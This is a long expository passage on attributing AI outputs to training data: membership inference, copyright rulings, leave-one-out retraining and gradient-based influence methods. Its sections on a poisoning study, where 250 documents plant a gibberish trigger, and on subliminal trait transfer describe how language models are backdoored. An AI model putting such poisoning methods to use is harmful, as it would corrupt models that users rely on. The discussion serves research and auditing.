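*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by coincidence. Suppose an investigator tries P prompts, and U continuations are plausible and about equally likely. The chance that a model not trained on the text would produce it is then at most about P/U. Even with only two plausible choices per token, there are 2⁵⁰ plausible 50-token continuations, about a quadrillion. After a thousand prompts, the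 chance of a coincidence is about one in a trillion.

Real continuations are not equally likely, so this is only a rough guide. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't reveal a source, nor does repeating text from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested Llama 3.1 on a novel that came out in 2025, after the model's training, so memorization should have been impossible. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model had roughly a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of producing even the most likely of about 62,000 passages. I find this control more convincing than the formula because it measures how well a good model can guess ordinary prose.

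In another control, Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, that Phi 4 had probably seen elsewhere. So extraction shows that a text was in the training data, but not which copy the model trained on.

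Failure to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but the model could reproduce almost none of it.

### GEMA v OpenAI

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case about memorized text. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known authors in response to simple requests. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that OpenAI's training on the lyrics was undisputed. The court had to decide whether the model itself contained the lyrics, but it did not have to infer from the output that OpenAI had trained on them.

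The court found that the model stored the lyrics, because they could be reproduced from it, and held that this storage was itself a reproduction under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that an exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made to assemble its training data, but not the training of the model. OpenAI had disputed who was responsible for the outputs, and the judges held the company responsible rather than its users. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that they did so because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models.

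GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The same court applied this reasoning to Suno, an AI music company, in a ruling reported in July 2026 (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work inexactly. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) notes that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

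### Membership inference

Most training documents can't be extracted from a model, even in part. Membership inference tries to detect these documents by testing whether the model predicts their text unexpectedly well. The usual measure is loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next. Low loss alone is weak evidence, since a document full of clichés is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

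*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger test called LiRA. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and records each model's loss on it. The tester then calculates whether the target model's loss looks more like those of the first group or the second. The paper also argued for judging such tests by how many training documents they identify while wrongly flagging very few others, such as 0.1% or less.

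False alarms matter because training documents may be a small minority of those tested. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, and a test catches half of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 500 documents correctly and 4,950 wrongly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to existing tests that limits the expected share of flags that are wrong.

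Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can prove that a commercial model trained on an ordinary document. The false-positive rate is the chance of flagging the document when the model did *not* train on it. Measuring that rate takes models trained the same way without the document, and outsiders can't make them. The available substitutes all have problems:

- Documents written after the model's training differ in topic and style. An older document may look familiar by comparison even if the model never saw it.
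- Documents from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the comparison then works only for documents from around that date. The developer may also have collected that source years earlier.
- An author's unpublished drafts seem ideal, but publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on fan pages and reviews, but not on the book, would still find the "Harry Potter" version easier to predict.

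Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA to models with up to a billion weights, training reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The test worked, but its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one) stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Guessing would score 0.5, so the test is far too weak to settle a dispute over one document. Researchers can also check their answers on models with public training data, such as the OLMo 2 models studied in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), but an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

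A page's owner can set up a sound test of whether a model trained on the page, but only before publishing it. The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the page's code. Later, the owner measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never saw the page, the hidden string has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. This holds only if the choice was random and the string had no effect on other pages, so the string should be meaningless text that nobody would quote. Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words, works on a similar principle. Neither method works for text already published without a hidden string or watermark, such as an old forum post.

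## Training again with data removed or added

A developer can test whether a document in the training data affected an output by training the model again without that document. This is the but-for test applied to training data. Because it is an intervention, it can show that a document affected the output even if the two share no wording, or that it had no effect even if they match word for word.

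### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the model's behavior when that example is missing. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define it as

LOO(z) = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data),

where z is the example and f is any measurement of the model, such as its average rating of the applicant's résumé. If that average is 2.0 with a certain forum post in the data and 2.5 without it, the post's leave-one-out effect is 0.5.

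Scoring each example takes a separate training run, so scoring every document in OLMo 2 32B's training data this way would require training the model 3.2 billion more times.

The other difficulty is that training is partly random. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). If the rating changes after one retraining, the change may have nothing to do with the missing document.

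Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much randomness in training obscures the effect of changing the data. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, several times per subset. They divided the variance between runs on the same subset (the noise) by the variance due to the choice of subset (the signal). The typical ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. Averaging over several runs divides the noise by the number of runs, so reducing it to a tenth of the signal would take about 35 runs per subset for the classifier and 4 for GPT-2.

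Those subsets differed by many examples, and a single document usually has a much smaller effect. Suppose retraining alone typically moves the average rating of this résumé by 0.3 points, and removing the forum post raises it by 0.01. For a margin of error no larger than that effect, the developer would need about 7,200 models trained with the post and 7,200 without it.

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same starting weights and the same order of examples. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with GPT2-small, a model with 124 million weights, and only 1,024 training texts. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the texts and 50 models that each lacked one chosen text. Testing the 50 texts took 2,550 training runs.

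Averages can also hide an effect. In a toy problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from one training run to the next. Similarly, a document could affect how much an applicant's rating varies between runs, even if it barely changes the average rating.

### Two copies of the same example

Leave-one-out can miss a cause even with unlimited computing power and no noise. A nearest-neighbor model is a clear example because it needs no training. It stores past cases and gives each new case the rating of the most similar one. Suppose it stores three applicants. Two are identical, with a 24-month career gap and a rating of 2, and the third has a 12-month gap and a rating of 3. A new applicant has a 23-month gap.

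| Deleted | Most similar case left | New applicant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24-month gap | 2 |
| First copy | Second copy | 2 |
| Second copy | First copy | 2 |
| The 12-month case | 24-month gap | 2 |
| Both copies | 12-month gap | 3 |

Every example has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the two copies together are the reason for the 2. The earlier example of the lamp with two switches has the same problem.

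*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) considers a simplified setting in which the data fall into groups and one example is enough to represent its group. It proves that if every group has at least two members, every example's leave-one-out value is zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with a small neural network in which only the point that had a cluster to itself had a nonzero value, so an investigator who trusted these scores would conclude that no other point mattered.

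Shapley values handle copies better. They average an example's effect over every order in which the data could be added. If the data starts with only the 12-month case, the first copy added lowers the rating from 3 to 2 and the second changes nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. This divides responsibility sensibly, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one copy, and computing the values exactly requires the result for every subset of the data.

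### An image generator with removable parts

The largest leave-one-out study of generated images so far is *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* in August. Dai and Gifford studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To avoid retraining, they built ensembles of diffusion models trained separately on different parts of the data, and averaged the models' predictions at each step. They removed an image's influence by switching off every model that had trained on it.

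This works only if every other image is still in at least one remaining component. Suppose there are four components and each image goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six images can each have their own. Switching off components 1 and 2 completely removes the image that went to both, while an image that went to 1 and 3 remains in 3. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Most ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components, which allow 705,432 combinations of 11.

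After switching off the components, Dai and Gifford generate the image again from the same random noise and, where there is one, the same prompt. They do this for every "unit" of training data, which can be one image, all images of one person or all images by one artist. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal produces:

radius = the maximum over all units i of distance(y, yᵢ),

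where y is the original image and yᵢ is the image generated without unit i. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference. Switching off components can also alter an image simply because fewer components remain, which would tend to make the radius too large.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. They measured distance pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a model used to compare what images depict. By both measures, the average radius followed an inverse power law, shrinking by roughly the same percentage each time the training set doubled. The law fit the pixel distances well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the OpenCLIP distances less well (0.59). The radius also shrank when the unit was a person or an artist.

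### Checks on the result

The pattern might have come from the unusual design of the ensembles. To check, the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on images of handwritten digits. For a set of 256 images and another of 1,024, they trained one model on the whole set and one on each version of the set with a single image removed. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensembles didn't create the effect, but for training sets larger than 1,024 images, the evidence comes from ensembles alone.

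Dai and Gifford also tested whether the radius fell only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided the digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data at every dataset size. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 images to 8,192. It also fell when they held constant the number of times each image appeared in training, and when the models followed text prompts or class labels.

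With ordinary images, almost any removal changes some pixel slightly, so Dai and Gifford looked for completely unattributable images by training an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) stayed identical whichever training unit was removed. This proves that such images exist but hardly supports the "often" in the paper's title. The stronger claim depends on treating a small change as no change, which may be reasonable for a picture but requires a judgment about how small a change can be ignored.

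A rating from 1 to 5 is much coarser than a picture, so with the random draw held fixed, most small shifts in the model's probabilities would not change the rating. If single documents matter as little to a language model as single images do here, most ratings would have a radius of exactly zero.

### When the most similar image is not the cause

People often judge where a generated image came from by looking for the most similar training image. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the supposed source. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose closest match was Thomas Jones's 18th-century *View of Castel Gandolfo*. When they removed all of Jones's work, the ensemble generated almost the same landscape. In another case, with only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter who made the closest match changed the image considerably.

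They summarize such tests in a false-attribution rate. Let p₁ be the share of generated images that keep the same closest match after the researchers remove that match from the model's training. (The search still covers the full collection.) Let p₂ be the share that keep it after they remove a random unit instead, which shows how often the match changes for unrelated reasons. The rate is

false-attribution rate = p₁ / p₂.

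If 60% of matches survive the first removal and 80% survive the second, the rate is 0.75, so about three in four attributions were wrong. The formula assumes that unrelated changes are equally common among right and wrong attributions. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

"False" here means that the closest match was not a but-for cause. If Jones's painting and a similar one by someone else were each enough to produce the landscape, an attribution to either would be false under this test.

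The earlier version of the work includes a comparison with ordinary retraining. For 1,024 generated images, Dai and Gifford listed the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of influence, even with a training set of only 384 images.

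Memorized images are an exception. Dai and Gifford cite evidence that commercial generators trained on about a billion images can produce near-identical copies of some of them, at a rate of around one in a million. Their power law describes averages, so a particular image could still be a copy.

### From no single cause to no cause at all

Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that a piece of data "didn't affect the output" if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If this holds for each piece individually, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

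The two copies in the nearest-neighbor model are a counterexample to the first step. Removing either one leaves the rating unchanged, even though both affected it. Dai and Gifford's explanation of their results strengthens this objection. They suspect that influence fades because large datasets repeat the same features many times, so other images can make up for any missing one. If so, they applied the but-for test under the conditions where it fails.

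Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that often no single image, person or artist was necessary for a generated picture. They accept that groups can still be responsible, and note that one can always attribute an image to the entire training set. In their earlier version, they trained ten models on digits or clothing, leaving one class of images out of each, such as all the sevens. The models generally produced fewer images of the missing class, an example of group influence.

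Nobody knows which groups to test when removing more than one image but less than a whole class. The largest dataset in the study has about 13 billion possible pairs of images, and Dai and Gifford did not study removing several sources together. Their fixed-proportion control removed randomly chosen groups of up to about 85 digits, but a group with something in common, such as every painting of an Italian hill town, would be more likely to matter.

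James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably show whether a resemblance to a copyrighted work came from copying or coincidence. He sees the paper as reason to think that attribution "will fail for interesting models", leaving courts to find other methods. That seems right for a loose resemblance, which many training images could explain, but long and distinctive matches are still strong evidence that a near-identical output was copied.

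Dai and Gifford also suggest that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access, one element in proving copyright infringement. But a developer's records could show that a work was in the training data even if the model could have produced the output without it.

It is not yet known whether influence fades in the same way in large language models. Dai and Gifford expect that it does, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than the type of model. Removing a small group of training texts can have a measurable effect on a language model. *LoRIF* describes training GPT2-small again without 128 of its 232,585 blocks of text, chosen for their estimated influence on a particular test passage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by about 0.9 on average across ten such passages. Removing the top 25% of blocks raised it by about 13, partly because the smaller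 dataset also meant less training.

### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers can also add data and train the model again. This avoids much of the trouble with redundancy, because they can choose a behavior that the model would otherwise almost never show.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added training documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

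They then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 200 at every model size. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but the attack didn't require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

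The experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers decided what to add and where. Each model also served as its own control, since it wrote normally without the trigger. Clean web text would not have taught a model to answer an arbitrary phrase with gibberish, and changing the number of added documents changed the result. In related experiments, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

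The example of the models with 500 poisoned documents also directly counters Dai's argument. Removing any one of these documents leaves 499, about twice as many as the attack needs, so each document's leave-one-out effect would be close to zero. By that test, none of them affected the output. Yet the researchers know that the 500 documents together caused the gibberish, because they added them to the training data.

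### A trait hidden in numbers

Poisoned documents at least contain the behavior they teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
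2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it often names the owl.

The result depends heavily on how the student is trained. One of Feng and colleagues' experiments used about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights. Another student was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With the most restricted add-on, it named the cat 87% of the time.

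Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect was a by-product of this technique, since it was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues attribute that peak to the choice of learning rate (the size of each training step). When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the effect grew as the add-on shrank. Other ways of restricting the student also strengthened the effect, as did using more lists. LoRA therefore helps, but it isn't necessary, since *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all weights free to change when the researchers put the trait into the teacher by altering its activations.

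Nief and colleagues' finding about context has held up better. One student model was trained, with a standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when there was no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Testing without the prompt could therefore have missed most of the effect.

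Researchers need a control student to show that the teacher's trait, rather than training on numbers in itself, changes the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used the same settings to train control students on numbers from a model without the teacher's preference for the target animal. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Transfer between unrelated models therefore does occur, but it is usually weak.

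*Beyond Owls* (2026) applies the same design to an ability. After training on answers from a teacher that had learned to count letters, one student reached 59.8% accuracy at the task, 32.5 percentage points above the original model. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts did not improve.

The trait is passed on partly through how often each number appears, which software could detect by comparison with a normal model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. But an investigator couldn't tell from these frequencies that the trait was a love of cats, and a search of the data for "cat" would find nothing. Researchers still disagree about the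 mechanism, but whatever it is, the comparison with control students shows that the teacher's data caused the difference.

### Planted causes and natural ones

An experiment with planted data can show that certain data is able to produce a behavior, but an investigator usually wants to know what caused a behavior already observed. Suppose the employer's developer takes a fresh model that rates this résumé a 3, trains it further on 1,000 forum posts mocking career gaps, and gets a 2. The posts lowered that model's rating, but the employer's model might have learned to penalize gaps from recruiters' manuals, examples written by contractors, or another model's answers. It might also be following version 7 of the scoring instructions, which favors continuous employment.

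Planted data are also easier to trace than most natural causes. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that meant nothing outside their own documents, whereas a low opinion of career gaps appears all over the web in different words. Adding 1,000 posts at the end of training, when the model sees little else, may also have a stronger effect than mixing them in with billions of other documents.

To link the applicant's rating of 2 to the forum, the developer would have to remove the forum's posts from the original training data and retrain the model several times. If the rating then rose consistently, the posts would be a but-for cause. If it stayed at 2, the posts might have had no effect, or the manuals might have been enough to produce that rating without them.

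## Estimating the influence of training data without retraining

Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each one. Most methods use gradients from a trained model. A developer can compute these estimates for millions of documents, but checking their accuracy still requires some retraining.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change the model, using the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of training. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to machine learning in 2017.

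Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)].

At the minimum the gradient of L is zero, because the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. Removing example z takes away its pull, (1/n)∇ℓ(z, θ̂), and the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ. The new balance therefore requires HΔ ≈ (1/n)∇ℓ(z, θ̂), which gives

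change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Multiplying by the gradient of an output f gives the effect on that output:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The estimate is large when the training example z shifts the weights in a direction that affects the output, especially if the loss is flat in that direction, because the other examples then constrain the weights only weakly.

The simplest case is a mean. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is also the number θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)² over the four values. For x = 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because it extrapolates from the rate at which the mean moves when the 10 first begins to lose weight, and that rate increases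 as its weight falls. With n values, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so for a million values the error would be negligible.

The output f also has to change smoothly with the weights. A whole-number rating does not, since a tiny change in the weights normally leaves it the same. For the résumé case, a developer could instead use the average rating implied by the model's probabilities. If the model gives a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, that average is 2.2, and small changes in the probabilities can move it.

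### What goes wrong in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches any minimum. A model retrained without z could end up with quite different weights, which the formula can't predict. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the estimate as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

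The Hessian is also too large to compute, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. A common shortcut called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian using much smaller matrices. This makes the calculation possible but adds another source of error.

A further assumption concerns groups. To estimate the effect of removing many documents, researchers usually add up the documents' individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data in which this can't work. Applied to hiring, suppose a model marks down career gaps only if it has trained on both of these:

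- at least one of two forums, A and B, that call gaps a sign of unreliability
- at least one of two manuals, C and D, that say to mark down unreliable applicants.

Training on A and C produces the penalty, as does training on B and D, but training on A and B, or on C and D, does not. No set of individual scores can add up to this pattern, because (A + C) + (B + D) equals (A + B) + (C + D).

### Following the training path

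Other methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They estimate how an example affected the model at each step of training. In the simplest form of training, a step on example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. This lowers the loss on a test case q by about η∇ℓ(q)·∇ℓ(z). The dot product of the two gradients is large and positive when the changes that help the model predict z also help it predict q. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

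TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(q, θₜ)·∇ℓ(z, θₜ).

TracIn does not account for how later training steps alter the change that an example makes to the model's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature of the loss is 1. Each later step shrinks what is left of the change by a tenth, so only 12% remains after 20 steps. SOURCE, a more elaborate method, approximates this effect by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

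MAGIC calculates exactly how fast the output would change with each training example's weight. It gives every example a weight of 1, treats the whole training run as one computation from those weights to the output, and works backward through that computation. The only remaining approximation is the one in the example of the mean, where the formula extends a straight line from full weight to zero.

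### Fitting a formula to many models

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. To fit one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and look for scores τ such that

output after training on subset S ≈ b + the sum of τᵢ over all examples i in S,

where b is a constant. Predicting the result for a new subset then takes only addition. However, this method needs many training runs at the start, and pretraining a large language model even once is expensive.

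TRAK produces similar scores from one or a few trained models. It replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It then uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products, and calculates influence in this smaller model.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually check such estimates with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model on random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and add up the estimated scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many test cases. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. If a method predicts the order A, B, C, D for four subsets and the true order is A, C, B,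 D, the score is 0.8.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, influence functions with EK-FAC 0.257, and TrackStar, a method built for very large datasets, 0.184. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint bell curve, which Vary and colleagues found to be a good approximation, MAGIC would correctly rank two random subsets about 94% of the time, SOURCE 63%, EK-FAC 59% and TrackStar 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

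A low LDS can also result from noise in the retrained models. Vary and colleagues show that noise divides the ordinary correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of noise to signal and R is the number of training runs per subset. At the ratio of 3.43 they found for a small image classifier, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with the usual five runs. They estimate the noise from the differences between runs on the same subset. After they corrected for it, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run score, with two to five times fewer retrainings overall. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets, which made the result from 32 subsets as accurate as the uncorrected result from 96.

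Retraining still limits these tests to small models. *GRASP* (2026) used a model with 50 million weights and a pool of 10 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

The LDS may also not measure what an applicant would want to know. *FrED* (2026) describes it as testing counterfactual prediction, but the standard version averages over training runs, so it concerns models trained on certain data in general. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the LDS can't evaluate scores for one particular trained model, such as the one that gave the applicant a 2.

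### Errors along the path

Researchers can test influence estimates for a particular model by replaying its training run with the same starting weights and order of examples, but leaving one example out of one step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such replays in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* to find where trajectory-based estimates go wrong.

One major source of error was that existing formulas assumed plain gradient steps, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. At the lowest learning rates they tested, it raised the correlation with the replays from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B.

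Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step with a straight line. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left after the example appeared. At the highest learning rate tested, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for Llama. Estimates are therefore probably least reliable for documents used early in a long training run, which make up much of a large language model's training data.

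Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran a similar comparison by removing 50 sequences from GPT-2's training data, one at a time. The AdamW method reached a correlation of 0.845 and MAGIC reached 0.833. They also ran simpler gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four GPUs. They checked accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion weights, so the runs on larger models demonstrate only speed.

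### TrackStar and the facts a model learned

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from the first test of a gradient method on the full training data of a model with billions of weights. The model had 8 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens of text. The method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each of 365 million passages, adjusts it for the typical size of each weight's gradients, and compresses it to 65,536 numbers. It then applies an approximate Hessian correction and rescales the result to a standard length, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. A passage's score for an output is the dot product of their processed gradients.

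Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with the BM25 text search on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They checked whether the top ten passages from each method included one that stated the fact. They also trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
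|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding ones that changed the prediction. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

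Some of TrackStar's results suggest how a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact directly. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The training passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. Other results look like noise, such as the podcast announcement ranked first for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

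When TRAK had to find the right sentence among about 300 candidates, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 (always putting a correct sentence first would score 1). Among all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. A method that works on a small test set can therefore fail on a full training corpus.

TrackStar has not outperformed text search in every test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models, then took one extra training step on each method's top passages together. With ten Wikipedia passages, the probability of a sentence the model had generated changed by 57% for BM25's choices and by only 8.9% for TrackStar's, about the same as for random passages. The comparison is not exact, because they left out one of TrackStar's corrections and measured the size of each change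 regardless of direction.

One method works backward from the output by training one copy of the model slightly toward it and another slightly away from it. It then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. In a small retraining test on four generated sentences, removing the passages it chose hurt the model's predictions more than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar.

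Training the finished model for one extra step on a passage is only a substitute for removing that passage from the training data. It shows what the finished model would learn from the passage, but if the passage states a common fact, the model may already have learned most of what it can from passages stating that fact.

### Different methods, different culprits

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the scores of 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that another model uses to represent a text's meaning) or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately at best in how they ranked 1,000 documents. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and the rankings from gradients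 and embeddings were almost unrelated.

They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

The study did not test which rankings were right, but two unrelated rankings can't both accurately estimate the effect of removing training data. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In the résumé case, a developer who wanted to clear a hiring forum of blame could try several methods and report the one that ranked its posts lowest. A reader should therefore ask whether the developer chose the method before seeing the results,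 and whether anyone checked the results by retraining.

### Checking influential groups by retraining

Removing a whole group of high-scoring examples and retraining takes much less compute than testing each one separately, and it is more likely to produce a measurable effect.

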